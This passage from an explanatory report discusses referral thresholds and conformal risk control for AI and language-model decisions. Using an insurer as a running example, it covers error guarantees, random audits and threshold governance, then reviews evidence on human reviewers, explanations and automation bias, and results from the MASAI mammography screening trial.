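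*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related analysis to language models' answers. It distinguishes these methods by what they control rather than ranking them from weak to strong. An insurer should therefore check whether a "1%" error rate means 1% of automated claims or of all claims, and whether the guarantee holds on average or with 95% confidence.

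### Targets that are out of reach

No threshold can meet a strict target without referring enough cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share for a model whose overall error rate is above the target:

(overall error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

The insurer's model is wrong on 5% of claims, so the insurer must refer at least 4% to a person to reach a 1% error rate. It could refer that few only if its score ranked the claims perfectly. At a threshold of 0.95, it refers 30% and still has an error rate of 1.1%, so nearly all the reviews beyond the 4% minimum are due to imperfect ranking.

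For harder tasks, even the minimum share of cases that must be referred is large. A large language model that extracted names from news text had an error rate of 24%, so it had to refer at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% target. For a set of factual questions with an average error rate of 80%, the minimum for the same target was 78%. Across 716 combinations of models, tasks, scores and targets, the best of three methods could certify a threshold at strict targets in only 80. Thresholds set by rules of thumb, with no statistical test, missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

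### Why no guarantee covers every case

All these methods control an average over many cases, so the insurer's 0.95 threshold could pass the test for a 2% error rate even though the error rate on holiday lets was 40%. A local measure is meant to catch such claims, but no useful rule can guarantee an error rate for every individual claim without assumptions about the data.

Suppose a rule must keep the error rate below 1% for every kind of claim, however rare, with 95% confidence. Compare a world where the model is always right with one where it is always wrong about a kind of claim that makes up one in a million claims, and right about the rest.

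A sample of 3,000 claims contains none of the rare kind 99.7% of the time, so the insurer usually sees the same evidence in both worlds and its rule has to give the same results. The rule must refer the rare kind at least 95% of the time in the second world. It must therefore refer that kind at least 94.7% of the time in the first world, although the model never makes a mistake there.

The same argument applies to every other kind of claim that is equally rare. Once the insurer describes its claims in enough detail, with exact floor areas, dates and repair costs, every claim is of a kind that rare, so the rule would have to send almost every claim to operators, even if the model were perfect. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the rare kind could be rarer still.

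Local measures avoid this result only if we assume that similar claims have similar error rates. That assumption is often reasonable, but the sample can't confirm it for a claim unlike any in the file. Even where it holds, finding no errors in the 20 most similar past claims shows only that the error rate among similar claims is below 14%, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the insurer would again need 299 claims with no errors, all of them similar.

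### What groups and neighbourhoods recover

A firm can get a guarantee for each group if it names a limited number of groups in advance and checks enough cases in each. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach for language models that can answer or abstain. The groups can also overlap, as in an example in Angelopoulos's 2026 paper that corrects predictions of reoffending across groups defined by race and sex.

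To show that the error rate is below 1% in each of 20 groups, with 95% confidence that all 20 statements are true together, the insurer would need to check 597 claims per group and find no errors. At £20 each, the 11,940 checks would cost £238,800. Only about 100 holiday-let claims pass the threshold each month, so that group would take about six months.

Showing that a group is unsafe takes far fewer cases than showing that it is safe. If the insurer checked 20 holiday-let claims and found eight errors, it would have ample reason to refer all such claims to operators. It could therefore start by referring small or untested groups and automate each one as evidence accumulates. If it finds a group by searching for clusters of errors, it should test that group on claims it didn't use in the search, since some clusters will arise by chance.

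Localised methods replace fixed groups with weights, which are larger for checked claims closer to the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe earlier work that aims for approximately balanced coverage across regions of the data. Such methods can keep the guarantee on the overall average, but they can only approximate the right error rate for an individual case. The approximation can improve if the error rate changes smoothly between nearby cases.

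But weighting reduces the amount of evidence. If 50 of the 3,000 claims carry nearly all the weight, the insurer effectively has a sample of 50. Even with no errors among those 50, it could conclude only that the error rate is below 5.8%.

### A full test on clinical audits

READY, a framework from Chatrath and colleagues, applies the same approach to the agent and its human reviewers together. They ran 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, which they split randomly into two halves. They chose each agent's confidence threshold on the first half and tested it unchanged on the second. An agent passed at the 76% target if the lower 95% confidence limit on the combined accuracy of agent and reviewers was at least 76%.

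To allow for luck in the first half, they chose thresholds that reached 81% there. Across all the agents and a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed the second test with this margin, and only 46% would have passed without it. A firm that picks a threshold because it just met the target on past cases should expect to miss the target on new cases about half the time.

At the 76% target, 15 of the 16 agents passed, although one did so only by sending every case to a reviewer:

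| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases reviewed | Estimated combined accuracy | Lower limit | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |

GLM-5.2's estimated accuracy was above the target, but 334 automated audits were too few to rule out a true accuracy below 76%, so the estimate did not guarantee that the model met the target.

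A system can pass this test even if many of its automated decisions are wrong. Based on the reported figures, about 22% of the audits that GPT-5.4 completed without review were wrong, as were about 16% of Sonnet 5's. Both passed because the reviewers' assumed accuracy offset these errors.

The researchers assumed a 90% success rate for every referred case, however difficult, and attached no statistical uncertainty to it. At an assumed rate of 80%, reviewers would have had to check 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases, 41.6% of Sonnet 5's, and every case from nine of the 16 agents.

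The framework also reports the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each chosen threshold would still pass, which is 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. A hospital could compare its own clinicians' accuracy with these figures before relying on the result. It should also account for the number of agents it compares, because each pass has its own 5% risk of error. A hospital that tests 16 agents and picks one that passed has the same problem as an insurer that tries ten thresholds.

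### When the mix of cases changes

Every guarantee so far assumes that future cases come from the same population as the sample. Suppose that in summer the number of holiday-let claims above the insurer's threshold triples from 100 to 300, with the same 40% error rate. The insurer now automates 7,200 claims and gets 160 of them wrong. That is 2.2%, above the 2% it promised, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

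Kotte tested a more severe change by choosing thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. In 16 such transfers, all with an overall error rate above the target, fixed thresholds missed the target 14 times. Thresholds that adjusted after each outcome also missed it 14 times, at each of the seven adjustment speeds tested. The update rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after errors, which would automate more cases, so the result for adaptive thresholds needs checking against the code. But in a test where the data changed gradually over time, adaptive thresholds cut the rate of missed targets from 60% to 4%.

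A separate monitor certified none of the 16 transfers, which was the correct result, but it relied on having the right answer for every case. The insurer has human verdicts only on the claims it refers. Complaints are a poor substitute for the missing verdicts, because claimants complain about wrong refusals but rarely about overpayments.

### Random audits of automated cases

The insurer can fix this by reviewing a random sample of automated claims, which it already needs to measure its operators' accuracy. The sample has to be random because choosing suspicious claims would overstate the error rate and choosing convenient ones would understate it.

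Suppose the insurer audits 300 automated claims a month for £6,000. At its usual error rate of 1.1%, it should find three or four errors. If it investigates whenever it finds eight or more, it will raise a false alarm about one month in 40. Each month, it will have about a 90% chance of detecting a jump to a 4% error rate, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise to 2.2%. Audits of this size can catch a serious failure quickly, but they need several months to reveal a smaller one.

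Looking at the results every day also raises the risk of being misled by chance. Kotte's most successful method, a form of testing by betting, avoids this problem. To test for an error rate below 2%, the insurer starts with an imaginary £1. At the largest bet the method allows, each correct decision multiplies the money by 1.01 and each error by 0.51. If the true error rate is 2% or more, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%, however often the insurer looks.

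This flexibility also requires more decisions. The insurer would need 302 correct decisions in a row to reach £20, compared with 149 in an error-free sample whose size it fixed in advance. One error roughly halves the money, and recovering the loss takes 68 more correct decisions.

An audit after payment can reveal a problem but can't prevent the loss. For deletions and other irreversible actions, the audit has to come before the action, which makes it a sign-off on randomly selected actions.

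### Long runs of actions

An error guarantee for each action can be misleading when an agent takes many actions in a row. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the steps are independent, a 50-step run has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of having no errors. For 99% of such runs to be free of errors, each step would need a 99.98% chance of being right.

In practice, an agent's errors tend to cluster. If an agent is 99% accurate at each step of a 50-step run, the share of runs without errors could be anywhere from 50%, if no run has more than one error, to 99%, if any run with an error fails at every step. Per-step accuracy alone can't narrow this range.

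Testing whole runs avoids the problem. A firm that checks 299 complete runs and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs contain one, regardless of how the steps depend on each other. Certifying each step at 99.98% takes roughly the same number of steps, about 15,000, and still needs the independence assumption.

*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. It lets the user limit the share of executed actions that are harmful. The limit applies to individual actions rather than whole tasks, so a user who sets it at 1% should still expect more than 1% of long tasks to fail.

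An agent can also reconsider during the run whether to continue. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, updates the estimated chance of success after each step and hands over to a stronger model when that chance is too low. The simplest version refers when the chance falls below:

helper's accuracy − (cost of referring ÷ cost of an error) + (cost of the remaining steps ÷ cost of an error)

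With a helper who is right 95% of the time and the insurer's prices of £20 and £400, the threshold at the last step is 0.90, the same as under the cost-based rule. If 50 steps remain at 10p each, the threshold rises to 0.9125 because handing over now also saves the £5 those steps would cost.

Shaikh also derives a better rule that accounts for what the agent might learn by continuing. He proves that the extra cost of using an estimated rule shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labelled runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. The proof limits this extra cost but not the error rate, and it assumes that the signals from each step are independent, which Shaikh calls an idealisation. In a first test on programming tasks, two of three predictions held.

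### Who may change the threshold

Changing a threshold takes seconds and can void the guarantee. A manager with a long queue after a storm might lower it from 0.95 to 0.85, a value that has not passed the insurer's test. A firm with a fixed review budget has to decide in advance whether to exceed the budget or accept a higher error rate when the volume of work rises.

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, a paper from the company Simple Machine Mind, keeps thresholds outside the model as a numbered version of the firm's policy. The people responsible for the deployment choose them, and reviewers can replay old decisions under a different version. Each decision record contains:

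- an identifier for the case
- the model and its version
- the probability of each possible decision
- the threshold in force
- the final result, including whether the system deferred

With these records, an insurer facing a March complaint about a January refusal can show that the claim scored 0.96 when the threshold was 0.95. The paper doesn't require a second person to approve a change to the threshold, but an insurer probably should, and that person should be accountable for the error rate rather than the length of the queue. The policy record should also include who made the change, their reason and the sample that supports the new value.

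Chatrath and colleagues set out what a firm has to repeat after each kind of change:

| What changes | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| The target, the price of a review or the assumed accuracy of reviewers | Recalculate the threshold from the saved records |
| The definition of a correct decision | Score the saved runs again, if they contain everything the new definition needs |
| The model, its tools or the kind of cases | Run the agent again and repeat the whole test |

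If a threshold fails its test, the insurer needs a new sample to test a slightly higher one, because the old cases have now influenced the choice. If a supplier updates its model every month, the insurer may have to check several hundred claims after each update before it can guarantee the error rate again.

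## How well operators judge referred cases, and whether explanations help

An insurer that measures its operators on ordinary claims will probably overestimate how well they judge referred ones. A referral threshold picks out unusual and ambiguous claims, which are harder to judge, and operators who know that the model was unsure may approach them differently. Many forecasts of what referral will achieve ignore both effects, because they use decisions that people made on their own and assume that the same people would decide referred cases the same way.

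Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this by asking people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of ordinary photographs, but 198 people recruited online were right only 58.4% of the time on 80 photographs that the model had referred. Guessing would have given 50%. The researchers had picked photographs on which the model was right half the time, so these were a little harder than a typical referral.

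A gap like this changes the threshold that the cost formula gives. If the insurer assumes that its operators get 5% of referred claims wrong but the true figure is 15%, it will set its threshold at 0.90 instead of 0.80.

### What to tell operators about a referral

Each person in the experiment saw 20 photographs with each of four messages:

| Message with the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
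| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred made them more accurate. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people expected a hard photograph and concentrated more, but they didn't record how long anyone took. Showing people the model's prediction made them less accurate overall. Compared with no message, it raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and cut it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. People already agreed with the model on most of the photographs it got right, so correct predictions had less room to improve their accuracy.

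With those two effects, showing operators the suggestion does more good than harm once the model is right on more than 63% of referred cases. The insurer's model is right on 86% of the claims below its 0.95 threshold, so the same effects would raise operators' accuracy by about three percentage points. Insurance operators may react differently, but a firm should know how often its model is right on referred cases before it decides to hide the suggestions.

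A hospital experiment found a less welcome effect of announcing a referral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. This has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient can have several at once. Each clinician decided three cases alone and then six with a model that scored each cause separately. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced all the wrong predictions and a few right ones. On the conditions the model had got wrong, or was treated as having got wrong, the results were:

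| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their earlier level, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they had without the model. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box to confirm they understood that it didn't mean this. Misses rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession. Clinicians always saw the cases without the model first, so the order could explain some of the change.

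The two experiments are compatible, because Bondi and colleagues hid the model's whole answer while Jabbour and colleagues hid only part of it. The insurer could face the second situation when a fire claim covers the building, its contents and a hotel stay. If the system suggests amounts for the building and contents but defers on the hotel stay, an operator may overlook it. The form should require a separate answer for every item on which the system defers.

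### When most referred cases are alike

Referral also changes the mix of cases operators see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three referral methods to chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed the condition of interest. When the methods referred 10% of all images, the referred images included between 38% and 48% of those with the condition.

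The team then asked 226 people to classify 150 referred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People were right on 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but on only 62% when nine in ten were. The same thing happened with galaxies that were not smooth, so people did worst on whichever type filled most of their queue. This is the reverse of a well-known problem in airport screening, where people miss rare targets.

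The most likely explanation is that people expected a more even mix of answers, so after a long run of identical ones they doubted themselves and switched to the wrong one. If nearly all the claims in an operator's queue are valid, the operator may start refusing some because so many approvals in a row feel wrong. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, but they didn't test a warning. Their participants were not experts and got no feedback.

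### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell good AI suggestions from bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier studies where explanations raised accuracy, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it looks like an improvement. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%.

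The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI or a phrase chosen by an expert. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

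On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either, even when an expert had written them. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern did not hold for book reviews, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes on them were easy for people to spot.

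Participants found out after each answer whether it was right, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Most insurance operators never find out whether a payment was correct, so they have less chance to learn when to distrust the model.

The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The EDPS recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale as remedies, but the experiments give only weak support for confidence scores and little for rationales.

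### What the combined evidence shows

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

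The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people beat the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI beat people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments with the same design, people alone were right on 81% of bird pictures, the AI on 73%, and the two together on 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to ignore advice about it.

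Referral helps only where operators are better than the model on the cases they receive. A confidence threshold can't ensure this, because people may do badly on the same cases as the model. In Bondi and colleagues' study, participants judging photographs without seeing the model's predictions were right on 66.3% of those the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI help did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did 0.35 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, so more capable models have not closed that gap.

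Two results did change. Experiments in which the AI gave explanations now showed larger gains over people working alone, and those in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. The second result is encouraging for thresholds, which also divide the work, but by case. Both results come from exploratory comparisons between different experiments, so other differences between those experiments may explain them. The larger gains with explanations also don't show that people caught more mistakes, because if an AI is usually right, any explanation that persuades people to follow it will improve their results.

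### Evidence that operators can check

The best recent result for explanations comes from a study in which people could check them against documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes work with a Los Angeles court that handles up to 30,000 debt cases a year in which the creditor asks to win by default. Staff must check more than a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the debt is too old. The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not, quotes the lines or tables it relied on, and lets reviewers open the original page with the passage highlighted.

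Sixty-six law students were trained for 80 minutes, and half were given the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases. On average, students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time. The gains were largest where students had to find the answer in many pages of evidence. Errors on the balance owed fell by 62%.

Students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some that they might have caught alone. They caught 94% of requests for more money than the original complaint had claimed with the assistant and 61% without it, though there were only 18 such cases.

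Every student with the assistant saw the quotations, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from them and how much from the recommendations. But a quotation lets the reader check whether the AI is right, while highlighted words in a review show only what influenced it. A quotation can't reveal what the AI failed to quote, though, so an operator who sees the clause that covers burst pipes may never look for the exclusion two pages later.

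### What an operator can see

These results suggest judging each item on the operator's screen by the mistake it could expose:

| Item on the screen | Mistake it could expose | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested decision | The operator's own slip | Helps when right and does more harm when wrong (Bondi and colleagues) |
| Score | A weak suggestion | People who saw it with the suggestion beat both people and AI alone (Bansal and colleagues), but nobody saw the suggestion without it |
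| Quoted evidence | A document the model misread | Reviewers were faster and more accurate (Worledge and colleagues), but nobody saw recommendations without quotations |
| Reason for the referral | A wrong or unusual entry on the form | None with operators |
| Similar past cases | A kind of claim that the model often gets wrong | None directly |
| Nearest case with a different outcome | A fact that could reverse the decision | Indirect |
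| Features outside the usual range | A typing error, or a claim unlike the others | None with operators |

Local measures supply the last four rows, which have the least evidence behind them but could still be useful. A repair cost far outside the usual range might be £1,800 typed as £18,000. The nearest refusal might concern a house that had stood empty for two months, which would prompt the operator to ask whether this one was empty too. Each similar past case should include its outcome as well as the insurer's decision, which may have been wrong.

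Bansal and colleagues provide the indirect evidence on opposing cases. When the AI's confidence was low, one version of their display also showed an argument for the AI's second choice. People then followed the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. People who doubt a suggestion still need to be able to work out the right answer themselves. An opposing case that includes a fact the operator can check may work better, but this would need to be tested.

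The insurer already plants wrong suggestions to check its operators, so it could run that test itself by adding the extra item to half of them. If operators normally catch half of the wrong suggestions, about 170 claims in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 65%. At £20 a review, the test would cost £6,800.

### Why local explanations can mislead

Many explanations come from a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. A surrogate fits worst where the complex model's behaviour changes most from one case to the next. If the insurer refers claims because the model is complex around them, it sends operators the claims for which a surrogate's explanation is least reliable. The explanation may still look as clear as any other. An operator might read that the model suggests payment because the repair costs less than £2,000, when the model's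 answer depends on a complicated combination of other details.

Such explanations are also hard to check from outside. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) treat a local explanation as a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model there. An auditor who sees only a sample of cases, with the model's decisions and explanations, can test a rule against other cases in its region. If the sample has no other cases in that region, the auditor cannot tell whether the explanation was invented. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs more cases when the regions are smaller.

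The region an explanation covers shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose an explanation applies to claims within half the range of each of 20 features, and claims are spread evenly. It then covers about one claim in a million. At 10,000 claims a month, the auditor would wait almost nine years on average for another claim to fall inside the region.

This limit matters most for claimants and consumer groups. An insurer that can run its model on invented claims can test as many as it likes that are similar to the real one. It should use these tests to check how well a surrogate fits the model near that claim before showing operators the surrogate's explanation, and leave the explanation out if the fit is poor.

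### Explaining the referral

Most explanations cover why the model suggested its answer, but an operator reviewing a referred claim may find it more useful to know what made the claim uncertain enough to refer. In *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, Artelt, Visser and Hammer propose a method that works with any model and any score. It fits a local surrogate, a small decision tree, to the referral rule instead of the model's answers. The operator then sees either the features that matter most in the tree or a small change to the case that would stop the tree from referring it.

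The second kind of explanation is a counterfactual. For example, an operator might read that the system would have decided the claim itself if the house had been built in 1940 instead of 1740, and then check the date.

Artelt and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with three types of model. In ten of the twelve combinations, the tree matched the system's decision to refer a case at least 78% of the time. In the other two, both on the same medical dataset, it matched only 31% and 50% of the time. They also added random noise to 30% of the features and looked at cases the system referred as a result. The lists of important features included 18% to 58% of the noisy features, depending on the data and model. Counterfactuals included 4% to 50%, because they usually changed only about one feature.

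If a bad scan garbled four fields on a claim form, this kind of explanation would probably miss at least two of them. An operator who corrected only the fields it named could approve a claim that was still wrong. The researchers didn't test the explanations on people.

Some local measures make the tree unnecessary. When the system refers a claim because the house dates from 1740 and its neighbours date from 1920 to 2010, it can display those dates. The measures in the Diveplane patent have this advantage because they already identify particular features and cases, whereas a confidence score of 0.93 doesn't show why a case was referred.

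### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Showing operators the evidence before the AI's suggestion is a common proposal for reducing over-reliance, but it did not prevent the problem in a study by Jabbour and colleagues. Clinicians read the patient's history, test results and X-ray before they saw the predictions, yet wrong predictions still cut their accuracy from 62% to 50%. The order may have helped somewhat, but the study can't show whether it did because no group saw the predictions first.

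A stricter version makes operators record their own decision before they see the model's. Bondi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reports that "cognitive forcing functions" (steps that make people think before they accept advice) can reduce over-reliance. Recording a decision first also shows the firm how well its operators decide without help.

Whether it pays to have operators judge claims on their own depends on what happens when they disagree with the model. Of the insurer's 3,000 referred claims, the model's suggestion is wrong on 420. If operators working alone got 5% wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would disagree with the model on 528 claims. The operator would be right on 399 of these and the model on 129. A second look at all 528 would cost £10,560. If it corrected half of the operators' 129 mistakes, it would save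 £25,800.

But operators may also give up correct answers when they see that the model disagrees. If that happened on about one in ten of the 399 claims, the saving would disappear. A safer design might send disagreements to a second operator who doesn't know which answer came from the model. If people and the model tend to make the same mistakes, as they did with the wildlife photographs, fewer mistakes will show up as disagreements.

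### Time, workload and skill

Referred cases take longer than ordinary ones, so the share of cases that a system decides alone overstates the time it saves. Bondi and colleagues estimated that referral would leave a wildlife project with about 1,000 photographs a month to review instead of 109,000, and cut the work from 302 hours to at most 3. They calculated the 302 hours by assuming ten seconds for every photograph, although they estimated that easy ones take about one second. If easy photographs take one second, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, and referral would cut the work about elevenfold instead of a hundredfold.

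The insurer could make the same mistake. If a referred claim takes 30 minutes and an ordinary one takes 10, automating 70% of claims removes only 44% of the work. It should base the £20 price of a review on the claims operators would receive.

Time pressure can also remove the benefit of review. The Los Angeles court's attorneys had about four minutes per case. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment that Worledge and colleagues examined, including six with defects that should have stopped them. Students who worked without the assistant rejected 73% of cases with defects of this kind. The students had up to ten minutes per case, but they also had a checklist and knew they were in a study, so time was not the only difference.

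Displays that make reviews cheaper and more accurate justify sending more claims to people. Suppose the insurer's operators improved as much as the law students did, from 12% wrong to 6%, and each review cost 26% less. The threshold given by the formula would then rise from 0.83 to about 0.90.

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Participants in the galaxy study were no less accurate at the end of 150 images than at the start. The people who tested Claude Code stopped fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but those commands were rare interruptions to other work. An operator whose whole job is to review claims may tire more slowly than someone who must repeatedly approve routine steps, but neither study followed anyone through months of work.

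There is even less evidence about loss of skill. Operators who mostly approve suggestions could get out of practice, and those who see only difficult claims might lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or retaining skills. The main experiments described here lasted from about 15 minutes to four hours, which is too short to show whether operators lose skill.

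An insurer can check whether operators are getting worse at judging claims on their own by hiding the model's suggestion on some of the old claims it plants in the queue. With 300 of these a month, six months of results would usually be enough to reveal a rise in their error rate from 5% to 7%. Reviewing these claims would cost £6,000 a month.

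## Results where thresholds have reduced human review

Medical screening provides the best evidence from real cases because missed cancers usually become apparent within a few years. The largest randomised test was the MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). The trial reduced this human review by using a threshold on an AI score to assign each scan either one radiologist or two.

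### One reader or two

In the trial described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a commercial program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, on a scale designed to put about a tenth of scans at each score. The trial team set the threshold so that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and, on scans scored 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

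The results for all the women come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings.

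| | With the AI score | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the trial did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. At 50 scans an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, this saved about 970 hours. But nobody timed the work, and the readings avoided were second readings of low-risk scans, which may take less time than average.

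Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter most for safety because they include those the readers missed and tend to be more dangerous. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI support reduced them by 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

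Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. The next rounds of screening should show how many of the extra cancers were merely found earlier.

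The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the threshold. The AI also marked suspicious areas and gave radiologists a risk score for each scan, and the trial team wanted this information to influence them. The team expected radiologists to look harder at a scan scored 10 and to worry less about a faint shadow on a scan scored 2. An insurer that copied only the threshold, without helping its operators find the problem, should not expect the same results.

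### What the last reader adds

Lång and colleagues' safety analysis, which covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group, shows how well the score ranked the scans:

| Score | Scans | Readers | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,000 |

The AI failed to score 306 scans, which two readers reviewed as usual. It gave a score of 10 to 7% of scans, somewhat fewer than the intended 10%, and those scans included 85% of the cancers.

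On these figures, letting the AI clear scores 1 to 7 alone would remove another two-thirds of the readings and miss six of the 244 cancers. Keeping a radiologist on those readings takes about 100 hours for each cancer found. Hospitals can use the cost rule to judge whether those hours are well spent only after someone puts a value on finding the cancer, and the same hours might find more cancers elsewhere.

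But the readers also had information that the score didn't use. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls happened because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A hospital that cleared scans by score alone would need another way to act on reported symptoms.

Other breast screening programmes have had similar results, but from weaker comparisons. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after a Danish programme introduced AI, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, false alarms fell from 2.4% to 1.6%, and radiologists' workload fell by a third. Other changes between the two periods, such as new equipment or different staff, could also explain these differences. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so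 the comparison has the same weakness as Anthropic's figures on Claude Code sessions, where users picked their own approval mode.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI with two other prospective studies and found an average gain of 13%, but advised against using the figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. One of them, ScreenTrustCAD, compared pairs of radiologists with AI on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The AI-alone result is the closest mammography comes to a test of removing the radiologist, but radiologists were also reading those scans.

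### Chest X-rays without a reader

Some companies want software to report normal-looking chest X-rays without a radiologist checking them. The software gives each film an abnormality score and issues a "normal" report for films below a threshold. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Lithuanian company Oxipit got the first European safety certificate for doing this. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends first running the software on a hospital's old films to see how many it could clear, then having staff monitor its reports on new films, and only then letting it report alone.

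UK radiation rules require a human to sign every report, so hospitals can't let software report films on its own (Nash and colleagues). Two English hospital trusts have instead used software that labels the lowest-scoring films "High Confidence Normal" and shows the label to staff (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023).

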